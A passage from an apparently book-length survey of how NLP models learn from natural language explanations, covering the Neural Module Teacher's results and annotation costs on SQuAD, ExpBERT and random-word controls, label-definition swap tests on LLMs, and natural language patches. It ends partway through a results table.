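People would hardly explain an answer this way unprompted. Workers received a question with its answer marked. Their instructions were to pick out phrases that appear in both the question and the passage, then describe how to find the answer using only expressions from a table, such as "within", "directly" and "starts with". The researchers called the results natural language explanations in a preprint and, more accurately, semi-structured explanations in the published paper. Explanations for SQuAD average about four sentences and two variables.

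A semantic parser of the same type as NExT's translates each sentence. "The answer is directly after X" becomes:

`@Is(Answer, @Direct(@Right(X)))`

If a sentence has several readings, the system keeps one that is true of the original example. It then runs the complete program on the original question and discards the program unless it returns the right answer with full confidence. This is a harder test than BabbleLabble's semantic filter, because the program has to find the right span among thousands.

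### Four modules

The programs consist of four kinds of module, each with a strict and a soft version.

FILL finds values for the variables. If an explanation marks "packet switching" in "How is packet switching characterized?", FILL should select "hunting" in "How is hunting regulated?" The strict version accepts phrases with the same grammatical role or type of name as the marked phrase. If it finds none, the soft version uses the language model BERT to turn phrases into vectors and ranks them by similarity. In one example, the variable Y is "highly soluble" in an explanation about where hydrogen has that property. For the question "Where is the divinity herself purified?", soft FILL proposes "purified" for Y, although it is a verb and not an adjective phrase. The program then finds the correct answer, "a secret lake", with a confidence of 72.48%.

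FIND locates a phrase from the question in the passage, where the wording may differ. For example, it should match "a promoter sequence" in a question with "the promoter" in a passage. The strict version needs identical words, and the soft version again compares BERT vectors. When Ye and colleagues checked soft FIND by hand, its first choice recovered only 41% of the correct phrases. They had tried training it on paraphrases and on phrases that refer to the same thing, but it worked best without extra training. FIND's errors affect other modules, because the program can't measure the distance between X and Y correctly if it has the wrong phrase for X.

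COMPARE checks distances. If the explanation allows a distance of d₀ and the actual distance is d₁, the strict version returns 1 when d₁ ≤ d₀ and 0 otherwise. The soft version returns 1 when d₁ ≤ d₀, and otherwise:

P(d₁ ≤ d₀) = max(1 − ¼ ((d₁ − d₀) / (|d₀| + 1))², 0)

The paper applies the funeral explanation to "When was Brazelton killed?" The passage contains "Brazelton was eventually tracked down and killed on Monday August 19, 1878". X is "Brazelton" and Y is "killed", with five words between them, while the explanation's limit is three. COMPARE divides the excess of 2 by 3 + 1 to get 0.5, squares that to get 0.25, and subtracts a quarter of the square, 0.0625, from 1 to return 0.9375.

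LOGIC combines the rules' scores with the same soft "and" and "or" as NExT. All the other rules hold for Brazelton, so the confidence in the answer stays at 93.75%.

The score falls more slowly when the distance limit is larger. With a limit of three words, the score is 0.75 at a distance of seven and reaches 0 at eleven. If the explanation uses the word "directly", d₀ is 0, and one extra word gives 0.75 while two give 0. Ye and colleagues designed this curve by hand and did not fit it to data. A confidence of 93.75% therefore measures how closely the rules are met, and answers with that score may be correct more or less than 93.75% of the time.

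### Searching for the answer

The rules can only check a proposed answer, so the program treats the answer as another variable and searches for the combination of values that best satisfies the rules.

Ye and colleagues illustrate this with an explanation of the question "What is the atomic number for Zinc?" It has "atomic number" as X and "Zinc" as Y, and one of its rules is that the answer comes directly after X. The new question asks for the telephone number of the Sunshine Cafeteria. FILL proposes these candidates, with scores for how well they correspond to the original phrases:

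| Variable | Candidates |
|---|---|
| X | telephone number (1.0), telephone (1.0), cafeteria (0.73) |
| Y | sunshine cafeteria (1.0), cafeteria (1.0), nyc (0.85) |
| Answer | 5 (1.0), 234-567-CAFE (0.80) |

FILL gives "5" a higher score than the phone number, presumably because it looks more like the original answer, 30. But the best combination under the rules is "telephone", "sunshine cafeteria" and "234-567-CAFE", with a confidence of 0.70.

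These candidates allow only 18 combinations, but ten candidates for each of three variables would allow 1,000. The program therefore uses beam search, which fills in one variable at a time, scores each partial combination, and keeps only the best few. If it kept five at each step, it would score 10 + 50 + 50 = 110 combinations instead of 1,000. However, the search can drop the correct value of X before trying the answer that would have shown it to be correct.

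When several programs answer the same question, the system has no label aggregator and, like NExT, simply follows the one with the highest confidence.

### An hour of explanations against an hour of answers

For SQuAD, unlike for classification, F1 measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the reference answer, averaged over all questions. If the reference is "Saturday, 2 February" and the model answers "2 February", precision is 100%, recall is 67% and F1 is 80. Exact match, a stricter measure, counts this answer as wrong.

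Annotators took 43 seconds on average to mark an answer and 151 seconds to give both an answer and an explanation. The table compares models trained on data that annotators could produce in the same amount of time. All the models use BERT-large, a version of BERT with 340 million parameters.

| Minutes | Plain answers | F1 | Explanations | F1, strict and soft matches | F1, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
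| 33 | 46 | 10.27 | 13 | 27.45 | 44.00 |
| 65 | 92 | 16.37 | 26 | 41.95 | 70.14 |
| 131 | 184 | 35.22 | 52 | 51.65 | 70.67 |
| 261 | 368 | 53.64 | 104 | 58.17 | 72.16 |
| 326 | 460 | 57.31 | 130 | 62.75 | 72.42 |

The difference is largest at 65 minutes, where 26 explanations gave an F1 of 70.14 and 92 plain answers gave only 16.37. After that, using five times as many explanations added little more than two points, while the model trained on plain answers gained 41. The full method was very unstable with 13 explanations, and its scores had a standard deviation of 17.74 points over three runs.

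The full method also trains on questions that nobody has answered or explained, but the model trained on plain answers does not. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the explanations with the effect of the extra text.

### What each kind of training data contributed

Separate runs with BERT-large show some of these effects:

| Training data (F1) | 13 explanations | 26 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
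| Strict matches | 21.11 | 38.35 | 47.32 |
| Strict and soft matches | 27.45 | 41.95 | 51.65 |
| Strict matches and pseudo-labels | 21.67 | 50.62 | 61.82 |
| Full method | 44.00 | 70.14 | 70.67 |

With 26 explanations, the 424 strict matches alone gave a score of 38.35. Adding 1,048 soft matches, weighted by confidence as in NExT, raised it by 3.6 points to 41.95. Unlabelled questions and joint tuning added the other 28 points. The model answers questions that have no strict match and trains on its own answers as pseudo-labels, with one step on soft matches after every eight steps on pseudo-labels. Once this training converges, joint tuning also adjusts the soft modules so that the programs and the model agree more.

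The full method added 31.8 points, about twice the combined gains from soft matches alone (3.6) and pseudo-labels alone (12.3). With ALBERT, a smaller language model that does better on SQuAD, pseudo-labels alone lowered the score from 53.40 to 51.77, but the full method raised it to 70.21. Perhaps the soft matches keep the model from reinforcing its own mistakes.

Ye and colleagues test the combination without joint tuning only in the preprint, with 52 explanations. The score there is 64.38 with pseudo-labels and 66.66 when soft matches are added. The published score with joint tuning is 70.67, so the tuning may have added about four points, though the two versions' runs are not strictly comparable.

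These results also suggest that a model trained on plain answers would benefit more from unlabelled questions if it started from a higher F1. Pseudo-labels hardly helped the model that started from an F1 of 21, so they would probably do little for one trained on 92 plain answers, which starts from 16. The full method's lead at 65 minutes would therefore probably remain. Pseudo-labels added 14.5 points to the model that started from 47. A model trained on 368 plain answers starts from 53.64 and might gain a similar amount, which would remove most of the full method's lead at 261 minutes.

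Softening each module in turn raised the score, but the most important module varied with the number of explanations. With 26 explanations, soft FIND accounted for 3.1 points of the 3.6-point gain, and with 52, soft COMPARE accounted for 2.9 of 4.3. In NExT, softening distances had made little difference. The Neural Module Teacher's scores varied by two or three points between runs, so the ranking of the modules is uncertain.

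### Noisy answers and a biased choice of questions

Even strict matches are often wrong. The programs from 52 explanations agreed exactly with the human answer on 72.19% of the 766 strict matches, with an F1 of 83.35. In one explanation, about the year a film festival began, the only rule about the passage is that "since" comes directly before the answer. If a passage said that a festival "has been free since 2001", the program could give 2001 as the year it began.

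To measure how much errors in the programs' answers reduced ALBERT's performance, Ye and colleagues replaced those answers with human ones and trained ALBERT again. They also trained it on the same number of randomly chosen questions.

| Training questions and answers (F1) | 766 questions | 3,095 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Matched questions, programs' answers | 58.09 | 59.80 |
| Matched questions, human answers | 64.25 | 71.55 |
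| Random questions, human answers | 71.40 | 80.09 |

The smaller set contains only strict matches, and the larger one adds 2,329 soft matches. Wrong answers lowered scores by 6.2 points with the smaller set and 11.8 with the larger. The choice of questions lowered them by another 7.2 and 8.5 points, even with every answer correct, because explanations match questions that resemble the ones people explained. Questions starting with "when did" or "what year" make up 30.6% of the strict matches, whereas Rajpurkar and colleagues found that dates are only 8.9% of SQuAD's answers. Removing both losses would therefore require correcting the programs' errors and having annotators explain a wider range of questions. Ye and colleagues note that their design may not handle questions that need several steps of reasoning.

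The method did worse on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches paired with Wikipedia articles. With 54 explanations, BERT-large reached an F1 of 34.90 and ALBERT reached 41.14, the same as ALBERT had scored with 36. Ye and colleagues suspect that some explanations were redundant because they were drawn at random from a larger pool. The rules also matched fewer questions, with the 36 explanations giving 107 strict matches, about three each, compared with 16 each for the 26 explanations on SQuAD.

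This result matters because the method assumes a large supply of unanswered questions with suitable passages. Search engines have such a supply, but SQuAD's questions exist only because workers read each passage and wrote them. Rajpurkar and colleagues asked for five questions with answers in four minutes, or 48 seconds each, so the questions that the method assumes are already available took about as much work as the answers. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this and say that Natural Questions fits their assumptions better. The method thus worked less well on the more realistic of its two tests. This counts somewhat less against the method because they did no further work on the parser's vocabulary or the modules when they moved from SQuAD to Natural Questions.

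### Counting the explanations that failed

The paper states that plain training needs 1,100 labelled answers to match the 26 explanations, which makes explanations 12 times faster. At 43 seconds each, 1,100 answers take 788 minutes, and 788 divided by 65 is about 12. But the 65 minutes include only explanations that worked. Most of those collected for SQuAD did not:

| Stage | Explanations | Share of all collected |
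|---|---|---|
| Collected | 2,065 | 100% |
| Accepted | 570 | 27.6% |
| Parsed | 163 | 7.9% |
| Validated on their own example | 130 | 6.3% |

According to the paper's appendix, a script rejected responses that did not follow the instructions, such as those that mentioned no variables or quoted words missing from the text. The appendix doesn't give numbers for either problem. Some of the rejected responses may have been careless, while others may have given a sensible reason with a typing error in a quotation. The form also had a box for questions that a worker could not explain with the permitted expressions. The paper doesn't specify whether responses that used this box count among the 2,065.

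At the next stage, the parser could translate only 163 of the 570 accepted explanations (29%), even though they had all passed the script's checks and the form had restricted people to a list of expressions. The translations it did produce were mostly correct. When Ye and colleagues inspected 35 parsed explanations, 91.93% of the sentences were correct.

At these rates, 26 usable explanations require 413 attempts, of which 114 are accepted. The next table gives the recalculated saving, assuming every attempt takes 151 seconds.

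| Explanations counted | Number | Minutes | Saving over 1,100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated only | 26 | 65 | 12-fold |
| All that parsed | 33 | 82 | 9.6-fold |
| All accepted | 114 | 287 | 2.7-fold |
| All collected | 413 | 1,039 | none (32% slower) |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because careless responses take less time. If the rejected attempts averaged 30 seconds, explanations would still be 1.8 times as fast as plain answers. They would lose their advantage only if rejected attempts averaged more than about 100 seconds. The calculation also treats the answers that come with failed explanations as worthless, although a model could train on them. It assumes that no plain answers are rejected. The 2.7-fold figure seems the most reasonable minimum correction, since those workers did what the researchers asked and received $0.50 for each accepted explanation.

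Some other choices in the comparison also favour explanations. Rajpurkar and colleagues recommended that workers who only answered existing questions spend two minutes on every five, or 24 seconds each. At that speed, 1,100 answers would take 440 minutes, and the original saving would fall from 12-fold to less than sevenfold before counting any failures. However, this speed was recommended rather than measured, and those workers answered several questions about the same article. The saving also depends on the model. ALBERT reached an F1 of 71.40 with 766 randomly chosen answers, slightly higher than with 26 explanations, so its saving is at most about eightfold.

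None of these figures includes the time Ye and colleagues spent building the parser's vocabulary and the modules. They call this effort non-trivial but hard to quantify, and expect reuse to spread it over many tasks. They also used 5,537 labelled questions to choose settings and the best version of each model, five times as many as the explanations were meant to replace. As with BabbleLabble, the comparison is still fair, but someone starting without labels would not have these questions.

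Much of the loss came from the parser, so a better parser could change the result. If all 570 accepted explanations had become usable programs, collecting 26 of them would have required only 94 attempts. Those attempts would have taken 237 minutes, a 3.3-fold saving in time even with every rejected attempt counted in full.

### Plain answers with better pretraining

An F1 of 70 was far below what models could already score with enough labelled data. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) puts human performance on this version of SQuAD at 91.22 and reports that models passed it in September 2018. The explanations helped reach a moderate score with little annotation, but within a year another method did this without them.

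Ram, Kirstain and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Question Answering by Pretraining Span Selection*, changed how a language model is trained before it receives any labelled questions. Their program takes a passage that mentions, say, "Roosevelt" three times, hides two mentions, and trains the model to select the remaining one as the answer. The training examples come from ordinary text, so this step needs no annotators. The resulting model, Splinter, reached an F1 of 54.6 on SQuAD with 16 labelled answers and 72.7 with 128.

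Writing 128 answers at 43 seconds each takes 92 minutes. The 26 explanations take 65 minutes, or 287 minutes if all accepted explanations are counted. Splinter has 110 million parameters, about a third as many as BERT-large. On Natural Questions it scored 46.3 with 128 answers, above Ye and colleagues' best result of 41.14, although the two studies prepared the questions differently. Pretraining takes a lot of computing, but the same pretrained model then works for any collection of this type, whereas each explanation covers a narrow group of questions.

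Explanations can still help when a moderate number of labels is available. Ye and colleagues found that data from 52 explanations improved a BERT-large model trained on fewer than 5,000 human answers, but helped little beyond 10,000. They suggest collecting a few explanations when a trained model does badly on one type of question, but they did not test this.

Current language models can answer such questions with no training on the task. *SAGE-QA* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a harder version of SQuAD that includes questions the passage doesn't answer. In a pilot study, the best prompt, written by an optimisation program, scored an F1 of 80.70.

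## Dropping the parser: ExpBERT and the test with random words

The parser was the weakest part of the Neural Module Teacher. *ExpBERT* (Murty, Koh and Liang, 2020) uses no parser and feeds the explanations directly into a language model. Its opening example is that married couples typically go on honeymoons. A keyword rule that looks for "honeymoon" near two names would miss "the newlyweds flew to Bali" and wrongly accept "Anna photographed Tom's honeymoon". With ExpBERT, someone can write that the two people went on a honeymoon, and the model compares this statement with each sentence.

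### An entailment model in place of the parser

Like LaSQuE, ExpBERT relies on a model trained to judge textual entailment, meaning whether one text follows from another. Murty and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for this task, then kept its weights fixed during later training. LaSQuE reduces each comparison to three scores, but ExpBERT keeps the vector of 768 numbers that BERT produces for the pair of texts.

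The explanations have gaps for the two names. "{o₁} and {o₂} are a couple" becomes, for one sentence, "Jim Bob and Michelle Duggar are a couple". BERT reads the sentence s followed by the completed explanation e_j and returns a vector:

I(x, e_j) = BERT(s, e_j)

The program does this for all n explanations and joins the vectors end to end:

v(x) = [I(x, e₁), I(x, e₂), …, I(x, e_n)]

With 40 explanations, v(x) contains 30,720 numbers. A second representation, u(x), comes from comparing the sentence in the same way with a short description of each possible relation. A small neural network predicts the label from u(x) and v(x), and only this network is trained on the task's labelled examples.

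No single number in v(x) stands for "went on a honeymoon", so the network has to learn from labelled examples how each vector relates to the answer. ExpBERT therefore uses explanations as features, like the 2017 email system, and it needs labels. For the Spouse task it used 22,055 labelled pairs, about as many as BabbleLabble used without labels.

Murty and colleagues wrote the explanations after looking at 50 random training examples per label. They wrote 40 for Spouse, 28 for Disease and 128 for TACRED, spending a minute or less on each. Each statement applies to the whole task, not to one example. The Spouse list has ten statements about marriage, such as "{o₁} tied the knot with {o₂}", five about children and three about engagements. Another thirteen mostly point away from marriage, such as "{o₁} is the daughter of {o₂}", and the last nine are mixed, including "{o₁} and {o₂} share a home".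 Because the system's designers wrote the explanations, the experiment doesn't show how well the system would work with statements from ordinary annotators.

### What the explanations added

The table shows F1 scores. All the methods use the same u(x) and differ in what they add to it.

| Added to u(x) | Spouse | Disease | TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.9 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Word patterns from the explanations | 53.3 | 49.0 | 64.4 |
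| BabbleLabble's parser, the same explanations | 53.6 | 49.1 | – |
| BabbleLabble's parser, explanations written for it | 58.3 | 49.7 | – |
| ExpBERT, one entailment probability per explanation | 58.4 | 49.7 | 65.3 |
| ExpBERT, full vectors | 63.5 | 52.4 | 67.9 |

The explanations raised F1 by 10.6 points on Spouse, 2.7 on Disease and 3.2 on TACRED. BabbleLabble's parser could make almost no use of the same explanations. It did better on Spouse with the explanations Hancock and colleagues had collected for it, which mention words and positions, but still scored 5.2 points lower than ExpBERT.

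The entailment probability, which is the probability that the explanation follows from the sentence, is the closest thing in ExpBERT to a logical form that is true or false. Using only these probabilities gave about half of the gain on Spouse, a fifth on TACRED and none on Disease. The rest required the full vectors, which can also contain information about the sentence unrelated to whether the explanation is true of it.

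Murty and colleagues also added the Spouse explanations one group at a time. The ten statements about marriage raised F1 from 52.9 to 55.2, those about children to 55.9, those about engagements to 57.0, the negative ones to 60.1, and the remaining nine to 63.5. They conclude that broad coverage helps, which may be right, but each group also gave the classifier thousands more numbers, and the last group, which includes "{o₁} is a person", added more than the ten statements about marriage. On Disease, six yes/no features from a database of chemicals and diseases raised the score from 52.4 to 59.1, more than twice the gain from all 28 explanations.

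Explanations seem to greatly reduce the number of labels needed. On Spouse, ExpBERT with 40 explanations and about 2,000 labelled pairs matched the model without explanations trained on 22,000. The paper calls this a 20-fold saving, although these rounded figures give a factor of 11. Even at five seconds per label, the extra 20,000 labels would take almost 28 hours, compared with 40 minutes for writing the explanations. On TACRED, 128 explanations and 23,000 labelled sentences did as well as 68,000 labelled sentences alone. These comparisons would overstate the benefit of explanations if the model without them was making poor use of its labels.

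### Replacing the words with random ones

Murty and colleagues tested whether the content of the explanations mattered by replacing the words in them with random ones and training the classifier again. On Spouse, the random explanations still raised F1 from 52.9 to 56.4, a third of the gain from the real ones. On Disease, they scored 49.6, no better than no explanations. Adding ten random explanations to the real ones lowered F1 slightly, to 62.4 on Spouse and 51.8 on Disease. The number of features alone therefore can't explain the results, and 7.1 points of the gain on Spouse depended on the words.

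Random words probably help because BERT processes the sentence and the added words together, so each addition changes how it represents the sentence. With 40 additions, the classifier gets 40 different representations, and some may preserve useful details missing from u(x). A frozen BERT can't learn to bring out those details by itself.

Cui and Chen (2023), in *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction*, extended this control by replacing a growing share of the words with random ones, so that "honeymoon" might become "frog". With a frozen model, the Spouse score fell as the share of random words rose, though completely random explanations were still better than none. The Disease score did not fall.

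The two studies therefore agree about Spouse but not about Disease, where Murty and colleagues found that random words removed the whole gain. The difference may come from the language model, since Murty and colleagues used SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific text, for Disease, whereas Cui and Chen list only general-purpose models in their settings. The Disease gain was small to begin with, so it is weak evidence about whether the meaning of the explanations matters.

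### Fine-tuning the whole model

Murty and colleagues kept BERT frozen because fine-tuning it, which means training all of its weights on the task, takes a lot of computing when the model reads every explanation with every sentence. Without explanations, fine-tuning takes little computing and is normal practice. Cui and Chen compared fine-tuned models with and without explanations. They had to write their own explanations for TACRED, so the frozen and fine-tuned scores are less comparable on that dataset.

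| Model (F1) | Spouse | Disease | TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT, no explanations | 52.9 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Frozen BERT, explanations | 63.5 | 52.4 | 67.9 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, no explanations | 75.5 | 57.8 | 66.8 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, explanations | 76.0 | 56.9 | 67.0 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, no explanations | 77.1 | 58.8 | 69.2 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, explanations | 75.9 | 57.0 | 68.6 |

On Spouse, fine-tuning without explanations raised the score by 22.6 points, more than twice what explanations had added to the frozen model. Once BERT was fine-tuned, explanations changed the score by less than a point on every dataset, and with RoBERTa they lowered it on all three. They also no longer reduced the number of labels needed. Explanations made training 20 to 32 times slower, because the model has to process each sentence again for every explanation.

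After fine-tuning, explanations made up entirely of random words did about as well as real ones on all three datasets. The real explanations had given no clear gain in this setting, so there was little to lose by replacing them. The comparison shows that these explanations were of little use to a fine-tuned model, but it can't show how explanations work, or whether their meaning matters, in a setting where they do help.

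Cui and Chen propose that explanations help by giving the model extra context, whatever its content. To test this, they replaced all the explanations with a single made-up one: the first name, four invented words and the second name. Each invented word is a vector with random starting values that training can adjust. With BERT otherwise frozen, this meaningless context scored 64.7 on Spouse and 53.5 on Disease, slightly above the 63.5 and 52.4 for real explanations.

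Their own results make this account hard to accept as it stands. When they kept the invented words fixed during training, the frozen BERT failed to learn the Spouse task at all and scored 45.4 on Disease, below the 49.7 it reached with no explanations. A frozen RoBERTa fell from 62.2 to 41.6 on Spouse. Extra context alone was harmful. It helped only after training on thousands of labelled examples had adjusted the four words, which were then no longer random. The experiment shows that a model with plenty of labels can learn a substitute for written explanations that takes far less compute to run, but not that the content of the written explanations made no difference. Cui and Chen describe written explanations as a good starting point for the extra context.

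Both studies found that the real words worked better than random ones on Spouse with a frozen BERT. This is the only result that holds up, and it is narrow. A frozen RoBERTa gained only 3.6 points from the same kind of explanations, and anyone with 22,000 labelled pairs would fine-tune the model instead.

### When explanations of single examples help

ExpBERT reads every explanation with every input, which becomes impractical with thousands of explanations. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, studied a system that searches for explanations of earlier examples that might help with a new one. In its simplest form, the probability of label y for input x is:

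p(y | x) = Σ_e p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)

The sum runs over the highest-ranked explanations. The first factor comes from a retriever, which turns inputs and explanations into vectors and ranks the explanations by how well the vectors match. The second comes from a RoBERTa-based classifier that reads the input together with the explanation. The system never uses an example's own explanation to predict its label, because people's explanations often reveal the label and new inputs won't come with explanations.

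Hase and Bansal tested this on an artificial task in which they controlled what the explanations contained. Each input is a list of 20 numbers. One list starts with 962, 1, 80, 80, 34, 40, and its explanation is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). The 1 in second place means that the label depends on the explanation's first pair, 80 and 40. The label is "yes" if the list contains more 80s than 40s, which it does. If the second number had been 2, the label would have depended on whether there were more 17s than 27s. Every list that starts with 962 has the same explanation, and the training data contained 500 such groups of ten lists each.

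Without explanations, the classifier was right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With retrieved explanations, it was right about 98% of the time. Training it on ten times as many lists without explanations raised accuracy to only 87%, so explanations can help far more than additional labels when they state a rule that is hard to work out from examples.

From variations of this task, Hase and Bansal derived six conditions. The basic one is that the explanation has to help the model find out something that it can't infer as well from the input alone. When there were only a few groups, with hundreds of lists each, the model worked out the rules by itself and did as well as if it had been told them. The other five conditions concern whether the system can learn to use explanations in practice:

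- Something easy to compute has to connect an input with the right explanation. When the researchers removed the group number from the lists, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%.
- The explanation of one example has to be relevant to others.
- The classifier has to be able to work out how to interpret it.
- The classifier has to be reasonably good before the retriever starts training.
- The retriever has to be reasonably good before the classifier starts training.

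The most surprising result came from testing the condition about interpretation, when Hase and Bansal shortened the explanations to the two numbers that mattered, such as 80 and 40. A person would find this easier, but accuracy was only about 75%. A model can get that score by answering "yes" whenever either pair meets the condition, which is always right when the two pairs agree and right half the time when they don't. The explanation appeared as two more numbers at the end of a list, with nothing to mark them as an instruction. Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that a model interprets an explanation as its author would.

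On real data, the system gave no statistically significant gain. With all the training data, it changed accuracy from 91.06% to 91.41% on e-SNLI, from 76.94% to 76.91% on SemEval and from 88.29% to 88.59% on TACRED. Doubling the labelled TACRED sentences from 5,000 to 10,000, without any explanations, added 1.28 points.

Crowd workers wrote the TACRED and SemEval explanations for NExT, where they helped considerably. The two results are compatible because NExT used the explanations to label new text for a classifier that had few other labels, whereas Hase and Bansal's models already had at least 5,000 labels. e-SNLI has 549,367 explanations, so a lack of them can't be the problem there. In one e-SNLI example, the task is to decide whether a description of a baby playing with a guitar implies "A blonde baby", and the explanation is "Not all babies are blonde." RoBERTa may well have learned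 this fact from ordinary text, and it is relevant to very few other examples. Hase and Bansal suspect that at least one of their conditions fails in each dataset but could not determine which.

### The same test with larger models

If adding explanations improves a model's performance, that doesn't show that the model used their content. To show that, an experiment must compare the explanations both with no text and with text of the same length and form but the wrong content. Researchers have since run such tests on larger models, though most of those models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

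In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B, which has about 60 times as many parameters as BERT-base, to rate conversations and write an explanation with each rating. Other language models wrote the explanations used for training. Mistral-7B had to learn to produce them, whereas ExpBERT reads its explanations as input. The table shows the squared error of Mistral-7B's ratings for how natural a conversation sounds, averaged over seven test sets.

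| Training text added to each rating | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 |
| Random words taken from all the explanations | 0.0154 |
| Random words taken from explanations of the same rating | 0.0150 |
| Real explanations | 0.0124 |

Real explanations worked best, but lists of words from explanations with the same rating gave about half the improvement. These lists contain no argument, though words such as "repetitive" probably still give some indication of why a rating is low. Shah and colleagues think that producing additional text also keeps the model from fitting the training ratings too closely. Hase and Bansal reviewed earlier studies that used smaller models and found no improvement from training them to write explanations.

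Experiments with reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, gave an even more extreme result. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to solve mazes. Models that learned only from solutions solved 10.0% of the test mazes. Adding correct records of a search algorithm's steps to the training data raised this to 79.9%, and swapping the records between mazes raised it to 83.3%. Tests with an 8-billion-parameter model gave largely similar results. A program produced these records, so they differ a lot from a person's reasons, but the results show that irrelevant training text can produce nearly all of a very large gain. In a smaller experiment, swapping only some of the records reduced accuracy, while swapping all of them restored it. If accuracy falls when only part of the text is corrupted, the cause could therefore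 be inconsistency rather than the loss of meaning.

The control can also show that a model uses explanations even when they don't improve its accuracy. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) put six solved examples in the prompts of four language models, with or without explanations. On e-SNLI, explanations written by people hardly changed average accuracy (72.6% with them, 72.4% without). But attaching explanations to the wrong examples lowered accuracy by 10.6 points compared with a selected set of matching ones, so their content had an effect. On a set of common-sense questions, the same swap made almost no difference. Content also mattered in *Explain-then-Process* (2025), where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were consistently worse at judging grammar when given an explanation of an irrelevant rule instead of a relevant one.

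Swapping definitions between labels is a stricter test, because a model that follows the text should then give different answers. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, did this with e-SNLI's three labels and measured agreement with the original labels on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct definitions and 0.74 on average with swapped ones. Such a small drop suggests that GPT-4 relied mainly on what it already knew about the labels, since a model that followed every swapped definition perfectly would agree with the original labels only about 20% of the time, which is worse than chance. Mohammadi and colleagues instead take such drops as a sign that models rely heavily on the definitions. On a dataset about mental health, where the labels are less familiar, GPT-4's score fell by half, from 0.35 to 0.17.

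Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, applied this test to political texts and checked whether training changes the outcome. They moved every category's definition to a different label, so the label "march" might now have the definition of a rally. Mistral-7B followed the new definitions in only 3% to 13% of cases, depending on the dataset, and kept to the original labels in 21% to 56%. Most of its other answers matched neither.

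Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the original labels, and both became more accurate on the ordinary task. When the definitions were swapped again, agreement with the original labels rose by 5 to 29 points in all six combinations of model and dataset. Agreement with the definitions in the prompt reliably increased in only one combination, by 2 points, and fell in two. A researcher who saw only the improved accuracy could easily have concluded that the models had learned to apply the definitions. However, swapping whole definitions is more drastic than what most users would do, and a model might respond better to a small change in where a category begins or ends.

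## Correcting a trained model with written statements

The systems described so far use explanations to train a model. People can also use them to correct a trained model that keeps making the same kind of mistake. A good correction changes the model's output only on inputs where it makes that mistake.

*Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) proposes correcting a trained model with patches, which are English statements of the form "if c, then q". For example, if a classifier of restaurant reviews labels "The tacos were the bomb" negative, a developer can write the patch "If food is described as bomb, then food is good." Murty and colleagues also describe two common remedies. A text pattern can replace "bomb" with "good", but a simple one also changes "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant". Fine-tuning the model on hundreds of new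 labelled reviews is laborious and may teach it that "bomb" is always positive.

### How a patch changes an answer

One component, the gate, estimates the probability g(x, c) that the condition c is true of the input x. Another, the interpreter, reads the input together with the consequence q, in this case "food is good", and gives each label a new probability, I(x, q). If f(x) is the original model's output, the patched output is:

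Fix(x) = g(x, c) · I(x, q) + (1 − g(x, c)) · f(x)

Suppose the original model gives the tacos review a probability of 0.2 of being positive, the gate returns 0.9 and the interpreter returns 0.95. The patched probability is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875, so the label changes to positive. For the sentence about the authorities, the gate might return 0.05, the interpreter 0.6 and the original model 0.1. The patched probability is then 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.125, so the label stays negative.

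Some patches specify the label directly, such as "If review gives 1 or 2 stars, then label is negative". These don't need the interpreter. If there are several patches, the gate scores them all and the system applies only the highest-scoring one.

The gate resembles soft matching in NExT, but it runs on every new input and not just during training, so a developer can add, edit or delete a patch without retraining the model.

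### Teaching the model to read patches

Murty and colleagues first trained T5-large, a language model from 2019, on the ordinary task. They then trained the gate and the interpreter on patches and sentences made from templates. For example, the patch "If food is described as wug, then food is bad" matches the sentence "The food at the restaurant was wug".

If the sentence used "greasy" instead of "wug", the model could learn that greasy food is bad and ignore the patch. The meaning of "wug" changes from example to example, so only the patch reveals it. The model could also ignore the sentence and answer "positive" whenever a patch contains "good". To prevent this, the researchers made the correct label statistically independent of the patch's consequence. On tests that required information from a patch, a model trained without the invented words was 55.6% accurate, compared with 70.6% for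 one trained with them.

The gate learns by comparing a true condition c with randomly chosen false ones, c_j. Training maximises:

log g(x, c) − Σ_j log g(x, c_j)

This encourages a high score for the true condition and low scores for the others. It doesn't ensure that conditions with a score of 0.6 are true 60% of the time, which mattered when the system had only one patch.

### Tests for shortcuts and side effects

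The controlled tests pair inputs where a patch should change the model's prediction with similar inputs where it shouldn't. For example, a patch about food that someone describes as weird should make the prediction for "The pizza at the restaurant was weird" negative. It should not affect the predictions for "The waiter was weird" or "The tacos were not weird". The patched model passed all the sentiment tests of both kinds. Murty and colleagues also tried putting the patch in front of the input, without a gate. With patches that specify a label, this gave the right answer in 68.7% of the cases where the patch applied and changed 36.2% of the predictions that should have stayed the same.

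The marriage tests were harder. The original model got 14.5% of them right, the model with the artificial training but no patches got 35.8%, and the patched model got 47.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the artificial training. Text patterns did nearly as well as patches, with 45.8%.

The next table gives results on real text, except for the row on literal uses, which gives results on constructed sentences. The figures are F1 for the marriage task and accuracy for the rest.

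| Test | Original model | Text patterns | Patch placed before the input | Patched model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
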